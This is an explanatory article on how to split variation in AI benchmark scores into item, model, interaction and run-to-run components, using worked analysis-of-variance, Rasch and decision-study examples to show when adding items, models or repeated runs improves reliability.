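# Item variance and model variance in AI benchmarks: when to add items and when to add models

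## Items, models and the variation in benchmark scores

An AI benchmark is a collection of questions, tasks or scenarios, called items, that evaluators give to AI models to measure something about them, such as skill at mathematics or readiness to refuse dangerous requests. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each item. Evaluators average the scores in each row and usually publish one number per model. The tables vary widely in size. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an analysis of 22 models on three benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, worked with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking.

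The scores in such a table vary partly because items differ in difficulty and models differ in ability. A model may also have a particular weakness that only a few items expose, or it may solve an item in one run and fail it in another. An evaluator who wants a more trustworthy result can write new items, test more models or repeat the runs, but needs to know which source of variation is large before choosing among these.

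### A small table of scores

The table below shows three invented models and four items. Each entry is a success rate, the share of repeated runs in which the model solved the item.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

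Scores vary more between items (the columns) than between models (the rows). Every model solves item 1 in at least 70% of runs, and no model solves item 4 in more than 30%. The model averages range from 0.40 for model C to 0.65 for model A. Knowing which item a hidden entry belonged to would therefore help someone guess its value more than knowing which model it belonged to.

A few cells fit neither pattern. Model C is the weakest of the three overall, yet it beats model B on item 2. On item 3 it scores only 0.1, while A and B score 0.6 and 0.5. Lower overall skill does not explain this gap, because model C scores within 0.2 of model A on items 1 and 2.

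Statisticians describe these patterns with variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. When sources of variation are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. Item variance is how much items differ in difficulty, measured by their average score over models. Model variance is how much models differ in their average score over all the items that the benchmark could have used. Item variance plainly exceeds model variance in this table, which makes it a case of item dominance.

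"Difficulty" here means difficulty for the models tested, and human judgement is a poor guide to it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the question writers' difficulty labels and how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

Model C's collapse on item 3 is part of the model-by-item interaction, the variation that arises when particular models do better or worse on particular items than their overall level and the item's difficulty predict. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives two typical causes. A model may have memorized one question, or a question may happen to be easy for one family of models.

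The remaining variation, called the residual, comes mostly from differences between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that two runs of a single model can differ by more than the published scores of two rival models. Repeating runs reduces this noise but does not remove it. If model B has a 0.5 probability of solving item 3, its success rate over ten runs has a standard error of 0.16, so an observed rate of 0.4 or 0.6 would not be unusual.

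Many benchmarks record only one attempt per item, so every entry is a 0 or a 1. A 0 for model C on item 3 might reflect a lasting weakness or an unlucky attempt. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that no statistical method can separate the interaction from the residual in such a table, and that doing so requires repeated attempts at the same item.

Real benchmarks mix these components in different proportions even when their averages agree. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. One asks word problems about simple tables, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on each. On the table problems, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more from question to question. On the logic problems, the pattern was reversed.

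### Why evaluators treat items as a sample

Most readers of a coding benchmark care about coding in general and treat its problems as a sample of similar ones. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one sample of all coding problems and notes that another sample would rank models somewhat differently.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) assumes that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The average score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the average over that population, and ordinary sampling theory gives its standard error. For $n$ unrelated questions marked right or wrong, with an average score of $s$, the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For example, a score of 84% on the 164 problems in HumanEval, a test of Python programming, has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points.

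Whether that error matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across the broader universe of similar questions). Only generalized accuracy carries uncertainty from the choice of questions. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

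Real benchmarks don't fully fit the assumption of random sampling, partly because questions often come in groups. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has several questions on each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. When Miller allowed for this grouping in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. Because the error roughly tripled, the questions carried about a ninth as much information as the same number of unrelated questions would have.

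The other difficulty is that the larger set often has no clear description. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a companion chapter, observes that benchmark builders tend to start from convenient existing data rather than a specification of the domain. The sampling error for such a benchmark estimates how much scores would vary across other questions drawn from the same kind of data, which may cover less than the benchmark's name suggests.

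### Two theories of test scores

The view of a score as a sample from many possible scores comes from educational and psychological testing, where it is the core of generalizability theory. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser published the first article on the theory in 1963, and Cronbach (1972) developed it into a book, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, with Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam. *Generalizability Theory References* (Brennan and Liao, 2020) adds that its beginnings could be traced to the 1920s. Classical test theory had divided a score into a true part and a single error, which Cronbach and his colleagues divided further by source. In their terms, a facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the test form, the examiner or the day, and a universe score is a person's average over all acceptable conditions. *Generalizability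 Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) illustrates the method with a study in which two interviewers and two raters assessed the anxiety of twenty disaster survivors. The variance between survivors was 1.84, and the variance from the interaction between survivors and interviewers was almost as large, at 1.82. A decision study uses such estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, which in this case was 0.33 with one interviewer and one rater and 0.56 with two of each. In a benchmark, models usually take the place of the survivors. Items are one facet, and judges, prompts and scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and turns its outputs into actions) can be others.

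Item response theory, which Frederic Lord, Georg Rasch and Paul Lazarsfeld developed independently in the 1950s and 1960s, models individual answers instead of average scores. It places models and items on one scale and makes the probability of a correct answer depend on the distance between them. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the logarithm of the odds of success equals the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is three units higher. Richer versions also let items differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The theory implies that an item gives the most information about models whose ability is close to its difficulty, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this relation to language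 models. An item that every model solves adds almost nothing to a comparison. For the same reason, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, a benchmark can have high reliability overall and still fail to separate the strongest models, once their ability is far above the difficulty of all its items.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when it is repeated on the same thing. A perfectly reliable measurement can still be wrong, as in Stanford AIMS Lab's example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. Variance components help assess reliability because they show how much a score would change with other items, other judges or another run.

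A test is valid for an attribute if and only if scores on the test measure that attribute (Borsboom and Mellenbergh, 2017). AI researchers tend not to ask whether a benchmark is valid in this sense. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they mostly treat benchmark results as synonymous with capabilities, so they report a good score on mathematics problems as a capacity for mathematical reasoning.

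Stanford AIMS Lab describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from one run to the next. Its items come from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are those that had the site in their training data. The scores are reproducible, but they reflect memory of specific solutions rather than coding ability. The same could be true of item 3 in the small table. If its solution was in the training data of models A and B but not C, A and B would lead on that item in every repetition. More runs would measure that lead more precisely but would not remove the effect of memorization.

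Structural validity is one part of validity that relates directly to the table of scores. It is the degree to which the pattern of scores across items matches the claimed structure of what the benchmark measures, such as a single skill that all the items share.

### Three claims an evaluator may want to make

The same table can support quite different statements, and each exposes the evaluator to a different risk.

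Some claims are about a single model's score, such as "model A scores 0.65". These claims matter when a score has to clear a fixed threshold, for instance when a developer will release a model only if it refuses 95% of harmful requests. The score depends heavily on which items the benchmark contains. Without item 4, the three models would average 0.77, 0.63 and 0.50, each at least 0.10 higher, with no change to the models.

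At other times the claim is that model A beats model B. Removing item 4 does little harm to this kind of claim, because it raises all three averages without changing their order. Removing item 3 does more harm, because models B and C would then tie at 0.50. Shavelson and Webb draw a corresponding distinction between absolute decisions, in which the difficulty of the test counts as error, and relative decisions, in which it does not because everyone faces the same test. Miller gives methods for comparing two models question by question, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to larger groups and tests it on six models and 1,497 questions. Published rankings often imply more than such methods support. In one public comparison that *evalci* re-analyses, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically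 significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The last kind of claim is about models in general, such as that language models find tasks like item 4 hard or that they give way when a user insists on a falsehood. For these claims the models are the sample, and three is a small sample. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which concerns audits of the brands that language models recommend, includes the number of models in its reliability formula, so that an auditor can work out whether a study needs more repetitions, more models or both. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also treats models and prompts as facets to average over. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) instead makes the AI system the object of measurement, on the ground that a benchmark exists to tell systems apart. Both choices are legitimate, but variation between models counts as error under the first and is what the study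 aims to measure under the second.

Claims about models in general also need a population of models, which is harder to define than a population of questions. Many models descend from a common ancestor or share training data, and new ones replace them within months. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) avoids such claims by limiting its conclusions to the models, items and protocols in its data. Whether it is best to add a fifth item, a fourth model or more runs to the small table depends on which of these claims the evaluator wants to defend.

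## Estimating how much variation comes from items and from models

The small table of invented scores has few enough entries to split by hand. Write the score of model $m$ on item $i$ as

$$X_{mi} = \mu + a_m + b_i + e_{mi}$$

Here $\mu$ is the grand mean, which is 0.517 in the table. The model effect $a_m$ is a model's average minus the grand mean, and the item effect $b_i$ is an item's average minus the grand mean. The remainder $e_{mi}$ is the actual score minus the sum of these three terms, so it contains both the model-by-item interaction and the residual. For model C on item 3, the model effect and the item effect are both −0.117. Adding them to the grand mean gives a predicted score of 0.283. The actual score is 0.1, so the remainder is −0.183.

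### Mean squares for the small table

Analysis of variance starts from mean squares, which are sums of squared effects scaled by the number of values that are free to vary. With $M = 3$ models and $I = 4$ items, they are

$$MS_{\text{model}} = \frac{I}{M-1}\sum_m a_m^2 = \frac{4}{2}\times 0.03167 = 0.0633$$

$$MS_{\text{item}} = \frac{M}{I-1}\sum_i b_i^2 = \frac{3}{3}\times 0.25 = 0.25$$

$$MS_{\text{rem}} = \frac{\sum_{m,i} e_{mi}^2}{(M-1)(I-1)} = \frac{0.08}{6} = 0.0133$$

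The first two are not yet estimates of model variance and item variance. A model's average over four items still contains some of the remainder, so model averages would differ a little even if all the models were equally good. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the expected values when models and items are random samples:

$$E[MS_{\text{model}}] = \sigma^2_{\text{rem}} + I\,\sigma^2_{\text{model}}, \qquad E[MS_{\text{item}}] = \sigma^2_{\text{rem}} + M\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}}, \qquad E[MS_{\text{rem}}] = \sigma^2_{\text{rem}}$$

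Setting the observed mean squares equal to these expectations and solving gives the variances:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{0.0633 - 0.0133}{4} = 0.0125, \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{item}} = \frac{0.25 - 0.0133}{3} = 0.0789$$

The three variances add up to 0.1047, and dividing each by that total gives its variance share.

| Source | Mean square | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.0633 | 0.0125 | 12% |
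| Items | 0.2500 | 0.0789 | 75% |
| Remainder | 0.0133 | 0.0133 | 13% |

Item variance is 6.3 times model variance. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the scores, is about 0.28 for items and about 0.11 for models. Model C's sharp drop on item 3 accounts for 42% of the sum of squared remainders, although it is only one of the twelve cells.

The method doesn't require the distributions to have a particular shape, but it can give a negative estimate of the variance between models when the mean square for models is smaller than the residual mean square. Analysts then usually report zero.

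### Separating the interaction from run-to-run noise

The evaluator can split the remainder of 0.0133 into interaction and run-to-run noise only if they know how many runs produced each success rate. A rate $\hat p$ from $r$ runs has an estimated sampling variance of $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(r-1)$, and the average of $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ over the twelve cells is 0.17. With 100 runs per cell, noise would account for 0.0017 of the remainder and leave 0.0116 for the interaction. With ten runs per cell, the expected contribution from noise would be 0.0189, more than the whole remainder, so Model C's apparent weakness on item 3 could easily be due to chance.

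With a single run per model and item, run-to-run noise can't be estimated and subtracted from the model-by-item interaction. In simulations by Stanford AIMS Lab, the estimated interaction is badly inflated in this case and approaches its true value only as runs are added. Designs with more facets have the same problem with their highest-order interaction. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs per cell because a single run would have merged the system-by-item-by-judge interaction with the noise. Each repeated call must also generate a new response, because a service that returns stored responses makes the noise look like zero.

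Evaluators can test whether an interaction exists by fitting the data with and without it and comparing the predictions. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the comparison has to use held-out runs of cells whose other runs were used in the fit. An interaction made of unrelated quirks doesn't help predict new cells, so a test on new cells would miss it.

### Estimators for incomplete tables and right-or-wrong answers

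Mean squares work best when every model has answered every item. Real leaderboards have gaps, so analysts more often fit a mixed model, which treats the model and item effects as draws from distributions and estimates their variances. Psychology experiments in which many people respond to many words have the same structure. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, showed how to estimate the effects of people and words at once. "Crossed" means that the same items recur across people, as benchmark items recur across models.

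Baayen and colleagues' worked example has 18 reaction times from three people, three words and two timing conditions, built from known effects. The software used restricted maximum likelihood (REML), a version of maximum likelihood suited to estimating variances. It estimated a standard deviation of 24.8 milliseconds for words, against 24.5 in the constructed data, and 28.3 for people, against 28.1. It was less accurate for the correlation between a person's overall speed and their response to the timing condition, estimating −1.00 against a constructed value of −0.71. Baayen and colleagues took the extreme value as a sign that the model had too many parameters, and simplified it. An evaluator who adds prompts, judges and scaffolds to a small benchmark table can also end up with a model that has too many parameters.

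For a complete table, the choice between mean squares and REML hardly matters, because in a balanced design they give the same estimates as long as none of the estimated variances is negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), in which seven language models score the same texts, estimates its variance components from mean squares for this reason.

Right-or-wrong answers need another change, because an ordinary mixed model can predict success rates below 0 or above 1. A logistic mixed model applies the same sum of effects to the log-odds of success:

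$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \mu + a_m + b_i + g_{mi}$$

Without the interaction $g_{mi}$, this is the Rasch model with models and items treated as random samples. Each attempt can be pictured as a hidden score, equal to the log-odds plus random noise, that counts as a success when it is above zero. The noise follows a standard logistic distribution, whose variance is $\pi^2/3$, or about 3.29. This number sets the unit for the other variances and is not estimated from the data.

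Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fit models of this kind to 22 benchmarks of AI agents, with added terms for scaffolds. Their models are Bayesian, so they combine the data with a prior distribution for each variance and return a range of plausible values. The priors keep the estimates stable when the table is sparse, but they cannot replace missing comparisons. For USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the data cover 13 models and two scaffolds in only 14 combinations, so just one model ran with both scaffolds. Any estimate from USACO alone of how scaffold effects differ between models must therefore come mostly from the prior. Repeated runs of the same cell are also rare in these data, so Hardy and colleagues leave the highest-order interaction and the response noise combined in the fixed $\pi^2/3$.

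Marginal maximum likelihood takes less computation than the full Bayesian method. It averages over all possible abilities and difficulties, then picks the variances that make the observed answers most probable. It gives only a single best estimate of each variance, whereas the full Bayesian method also shows how uncertain each estimate is.

### Shares on different scales

The same twelve success rates give quite different shares of variation depending on how the analyst treats them. The next table treats the rates as exact probabilities, so the whole remainder is interaction. The log-odds rows come from converting each rate to log-odds and repeating the mean-square calculation. "Answer noise" is the variation of a single right-or-wrong attempt, which averages 0.17 on the raw scale and is fixed at 3.29 on the log-odds scale.

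| Scale and unit | Models | Items | Interaction | Answer noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, success rates | 12% | 75% | 13% | left out |
| Raw, single attempts | 5% | 29% | 5% | 62% |
| Log-odds, noise left out | 16% | 71% | 13% | left out |
| Log-odds, noise included | 7% | 33% | 6% | 54% |

For the same models and items, the item share ranges from 29% to 75% depending on the conventions used. A reader who compared 75% in one paper with 33% in another might wrongly conclude that the benchmarks differ. Taking the ratio of item variance to model variance removes the effect of answer noise but not of scale. The ratio is 6.3 on the raw scale and 4.4 in log-odds.

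The raw and log-odds scales give different estimates of interaction because the curve that links them is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. Suppose one model is one log-odds unit more able than another. On an item whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, their success rates are 50% and 73%. On an item three units easier, they are 95% and 98%. The gap in log-odds is the same on both items, so there is no interaction between these models and items in a logistic model. On the raw scale the gap shrinks from 23 points to 3, and that change counts as interaction in an analysis of variance.

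Averages do not carry over between the scales either. *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient* (Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth, 2017) attributes this to Jensen's inequality, the rule that a curved function of an average differs from the average of the function. If a model's log-odds of success have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 across items, it solves the average item 88% of the time but scores only about 78% on the benchmark. The paper also describes two ways to define the noise on the log-odds scale, either as the fixed $\pi^2/3$ or as an approximation that depends on the success rate and is never below 4 for single answers. An analyst can use either but has to state which.

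A ratio of item variation to model variation is clear only if the measure of variation is given. *Timeline-Bench* (2026), a test of video-editing agents, fits a Rasch model to human votes and finds that tasks vary 2.6 times as much as agents. The variance ratio is 2.6 if this figure compares variances and 6.8 if it compares standard deviations.

### Why the spread of fitted abilities is too large

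Many analysts fit an ability for each model first and then compute the variance of the fitted values. This overstates model variance, because estimation error spreads the fitted abilities further apart than the true ones. Stanford AIMS Lab derives the size of the excess. Write the fitted ability as the true ability plus an error:

$$\hat\theta_m = \theta_m + \varepsilon_m, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon_m) = SE_m^2$$

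If the error is independent of the true ability, the two variances add, so $\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta_m) = \sigma^2_{\text{model}} + SE_m^2$. The observed spread of the fitted abilities reflects the average of this quantity over models. Subtracting the average squared standard error therefore gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) - \overline{SE^2}$$

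In the Rasch model, the squared standard error of a model's estimated ability is 1 divided by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the items, where $p$ is the model's probability of solving each item. For 25 items that a model solves half the time, it is 0.16. If the true variance in ability among a group of similar models is 0.10, their estimated abilities will have a variance of about 0.26, most of it from error. With 400 such items, error adds only 0.01. The squared standard error is larger when the items are easy, and would be 0.84 for 25 items with a 95% success rate.

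The mean-square method already includes this correction. The three model averages in the small table have a variance of 0.0158. Each average has an error variance of 0.0133 divided by four items, or 0.0033. Subtracting this from 0.0158 gives the 0.0125 found earlier.

Estimates of item variance also need to be corrected for run noise, because a few runs measure each item's difficulty only roughly. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) removes run noise from the variance between tasks before computing the error of a benchmark average. In its example of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the average has a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 0.025, which is far too small because extra runs only improve the estimates for the same 20 tasks.

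### Too few models

Benchmarks often have hundreds of items but only a few dozen models, so item variance is usually measured more precisely than model variance. The small table has only three models. If the model effects follow a normal distribution and the remainder is treated as known, the 95% confidence interval for model variance runs from about 0.001 to 0.62. The upper end is impossible, since numbers between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25. The same calculation for the four items also gives a wide interval for item variance, from 0.02 to 1.15. The table can therefore illustrate item dominance, but it has far too few rows and columns to establish it.

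Even a few dozen models can give an imprecise estimate of model variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* used 42 systems and found that the bootstrap interval for system variance, calculated by repeating the analysis on many simulated versions of the data, exceeded 100% of the estimate. The smallest difference between systems that the benchmark could detect does not depend on system variance, and its interval was only about 7% either side. The 42 systems were 14 models under three prompt configurations each, so they probably provided less information about how much models vary than 42 unrelated systems would have.

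Models from the same family tend to perform similarly, which further reduces the effective number of models. *OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks inside the Roblox game engine, tested 13 models from four developers. About 79% of the variance in ability lay between the developers' model families (95% interval 71% to 87%). Randomly shuffling the family labels lowered this figure to 25%. For estimating model variance, 13 models that fall into four tight groups may provide little more information than four unrelated models.

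### Scores near 0 or 1

Near 0% and 100%, the raw scale compresses differences between models and the log-odds scale stretches them. Models that all score above 95% can differ by at most five points on the raw scale, but on the log-odds scale the step from 98% to 99% is about as large as the step from 50% to 67%. A cell with no successes or no failures has no finite log-odds, so its position on that scale depends on an assumption the analyst adds.

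*OpenGameEval* shows how much variance estimates can depend on that assumption. Each of the 13 models attempted each of 84 core tasks 16 times, and in 54.7% of the model-task pairs the model either always passed or always failed. No model ever solved six of the tasks. The estimated standard deviation of task difficulty was 1.50 in the main analysis, which used fairly tight priors, and 8.04 with looser priors. Both analyses fixed the variance of model ability at 1, so item variance went from about 2 times model variance to about 65 times on the same data. The order of the tasks by difficulty barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.999, and *OpenGameEval* therefore interprets the order of the difficulties but not their size. Variance shares depend on size, so the stable order does not make them reliable.

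Hardy and colleagues argue for modeling right-or-wrong answers directly, because methods that assume normally distributed scores are most misleading near the floor and the ceiling. Experience with *OpenGameEval* suggests that a logistic model can also mislead when most cells are extreme, because its estimates can then depend on the choice of priors. Refitting with different priors at least shows whether a reported share of variation depends on them.

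### More variation than the binomial allows

All the calculations of run-to-run noise so far assume that repeated attempts are like independent tosses of one coin, which makes the number of successes binomial. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial predicts, especially for agents. Statisticians call this excess variation overdispersion.

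Their model keeps the abilities and difficulties of the Rasch model but replaces the binomial with a beta-binomial. The success probability is no longer fixed by ability and difficulty. It varies around the Rasch prediction according to a beta distribution, and one parameter, $\kappa$, controls how tightly. For $n$ runs with an average success probability $p$, the variance of the number of successes becomes

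$$np(1-p)\left[1 + \frac{n-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

When $\kappa$ is very large, the distribution is close to binomial. With ten runs, $p = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 4$, the variance is 2.8 times the binomial value, and the standard deviation rises from 1.6 successes to 2.6.

Buran and Čadek applied the model to AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, which tests agents on tasks that require software tools. The beta-binomial version fit much better on both. The rankings barely changed, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. A leaderboard built with those methods could therefore rank models in nearly the right order but present too many of the gaps between them as real.

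*HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, offers separate support. Its beta-binomial Rasch model beat the binomial one by 155 points of expected log predictive density, which measures how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to, with a standard error of 21. Letting items differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones did not improve the model. A model that uses a beta distribution still needs item effects. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which uses mixtures of beta distributions for evaluations with few runs, lists as a limitation that it does not model shared question difficulty.

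The right remedy depends on the source of the excess variation. If the analyst fits the statistical model to one count of successes per cell, all the runs in a cell share a single draw from the beta distribution. An AI model with a lasting weakness on one item would produce the same pattern, so $\kappa$ may reflect both the model-by-item interaction and instability between runs. Collecting the runs in several batches on different days would help separate the two, because a lasting weakness would reappear in every batch.

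## When more items help and when more models help

Once an evaluator has estimated the variance components, a decision study can show how much adding items, models or runs would improve the results. Suppose a benchmark of right-or-wrong items has a model variance of 0.01, an item variance of 0.06, and a variance of 0.15 for the interaction and residual together. The item variance is six times the model variance, which is a clear case of item dominance. Item dominance alone is not a reason to add items, because item difficulty is a source of error for some claims and has no effect on others.

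### Scores and rankings

Suppose every model answers the same 100 items. Their difficulty shifts every average about equally, so only the interaction and the residual can disturb the ranking. Averaging over $I$ items divides the variance of these two by $I$, and the relative reliability of the averages is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rem}}/I} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0015} = 0.87$$

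A claim about the score itself is more demanding, because item variance also counts as error. The absolute reliability is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{model}} + (\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rem}})/I} = \frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.0021} = 0.83$$

Raising the item variance from 0.06 to 0.09 leaves the relative reliability at 0.87 and lowers the absolute reliability to 0.81. Item dominance is therefore not evidence that a ranking is unreliable. Adding items improves both reliabilities. With an item variance of 0.06, the benchmark needs 135 items to reach a reliability of 0.90 for rankings and 189 to reach it for scores. With an item variance of 0.09, it needs 216 for scores.

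The four-item table of invented scores shows a much larger gap between the two coefficients. Its variance components were 0.0125 for models, 0.0789 for items and 0.0133 for the remainder, which give a relative reliability of 0.79 and an absolute reliability of 0.35. An evaluator who wants to rank models A, B and C needs only one more item to bring relative reliability above 0.80. An evaluator who wants to report that model A scores 0.65 would need about 30 items in total to bring absolute reliability to the same level.

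Neither formula includes the number of models. In the invented benchmark, a single model's score on 100 items has a standard error of 4.6 points as an estimate of its score on all possible items, and testing ten other models does not change that error. Testing them can change the reliability, however, because reliability depends on how much the models' scores differ. Among a group of similar frontier models with a variance of only 0.0025, the relative reliability of the same 100 items is 0.625. Adding a few weak, older models would raise this figure without making any comparison between the frontier models more precise.

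Published coefficients also need care because the same name can refer to different quantities. Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for two of them in one chapter. The first is model variance divided by the sum of all the components, including item variance. For the invented benchmark this gives 0.01 / 0.22, or 0.045, which looks alarming next to 0.87, but it is the absolute reliability of a single answer to a single item, and it counts the item's difficulty as error. The second, used for designing evaluations, divides the error components by the numbers of items and raters and leaves out item variance, which gives relative reliability.

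Item difficulty cancels out of a ranking only if all the models answer the same items. If the evaluator draws a different random set of 100 items for each model, a model can rank higher because its set was easier. Item variance then counts as error for the ranking too, and reliability falls from 0.87 to 0.83.

### Comparing two models on the same items

The cancellation is easiest to see with two models. Subtracting model B's score from model A's on the same item removes the grand mean and the item effect:

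$$X_{Ai} - X_{Bi} = (a_A - a_B) + (e_{Ai} - e_{Bi})$$

The two remainders each have a variance of 0.15, so the average difference over 100 items has a standard error of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.15/100}$, or about 5.5 points. A gap has to exceed 10.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. If each model had answered its own 100 items, the standard error would be $\sqrt{2 \times 0.21/100}$, or 6.5 points.

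Pairing makes a much larger difference in the small table, where item difficulty varies widely. Model A beats model B by 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 on the four items. The average gap of 0.15 has a standard error of 0.03 if the analyst uses these differences, and 0.20 if the analyst treats the two rows as unrelated. Model B's scores minus model C's are 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 and 0, which average 0.10 with a standard error of 0.11. The evidence that A beats B is therefore much stronger than the evidence that B beats C. A single error bar for each model could not show this, because the standard error of a gap depends on which two models are compared.

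A paired comparison also needs no other models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends it partly because the inference rests on the sample of items, not on the small number of models tested.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, made paired comparisons between all models on many benchmarks, using millions of answers from public leaderboards and controlled experiments. Wang uses "prediction noise" for the error from run-to-run variation and "data noise" for the error from the choice of questions. In a paired comparison, the item difficulty shared by both models cancels, so data noise comes only from the model-by-item interaction.

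Wang's example for HumanEval shows what pairing and repeated answers can each contribute. It assumes typical models that solve about half of the problems.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
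| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The gap was wider when Wang used the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. Data noise there was about a sixth of prediction noise, so averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error to 0.24 of its original size. The evaluator would need about 17 times as many tasks to get the same improvement by adding tasks instead.

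This balance depends on how much randomness the models use when generating answers. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, most of the noise was prediction noise when the models sampled with a fair amount of randomness, and most was data noise when they sampled with little. The total noise stayed about the same, so making a model nearly deterministic doesn't remove the error. The model gives the same lucky or unlucky answer every time, and more runs can't average it away.

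Wang also offers a rule of thumb for the total, which is that when two models have similar scores near $p$, the variance of their difference on one item is about $p(1-p)$. Readers can then judge a published gap from the scores and the number of items. One model's right-or-wrong answers have a variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rem}}$, which also equals $p(1-p)$, while a paired difference has a variance of $2\sigma^2_{\text{rem}}$. These two variances are equal only if shared difficulty makes up half of the variance in a model's answers. In the invented benchmark it makes up 29%, so the rule would give a standard error of 4.6 points instead of the correct 5.5. Wang found that the rule also fails on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models score near chance, because their guesses are then nearly independent.

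This is consistent with item dominance, because difficulty can be the largest component of variance in single scores and still contribute nothing to a paired difference. The benefit of repeated runs depends on how the remaining 0.15 divides between interaction and run noise. Suppose the interaction is 0.03 and the run noise is 0.12. Ten runs per item would lower the standard error of the difference from 5.5 points to 2.9, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 2.4. The evaluator could also reach 2.9 points with about 360 items and one run each. That takes 360 answers per model instead of 1,000, but it requires writing 260 new items. Repeated runs therefore make more sense when writing items is expensive relative to collecting answers, and new items make more sense otherwise.

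Repeated runs also show which model has the higher average success rate per attempt. Wang gives the example of two models that solve every question with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. But if users can ask many times and take the most common answer, both models will approach 100%, and the 30-point gap will disappear.

### Claims about models in general

For a claim about models in general, the estimate is the average over all models and all items in the table, and both are samples. Its variance is

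$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rem}}}{MI}$$

With 10 models and 100 items, the variance is 0.00100 + 0.00060 + 0.00015 = 0.00175, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Doubling the models lowers the variance to 0.00118, while doubling the items lowers it only to 0.00138. Adding models helps more, even though item variance is six times model variance, because the benchmark already has ten times as many items as models. With 10 models, adding items cannot bring the standard error below 3.2 points.

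The best way to divide a fixed number of answers follows from the same formula. If $N = MI$ is fixed, the last term is fixed too, and replacing $M$ with $N/I$ in the others leaves

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}\, I}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I}$$

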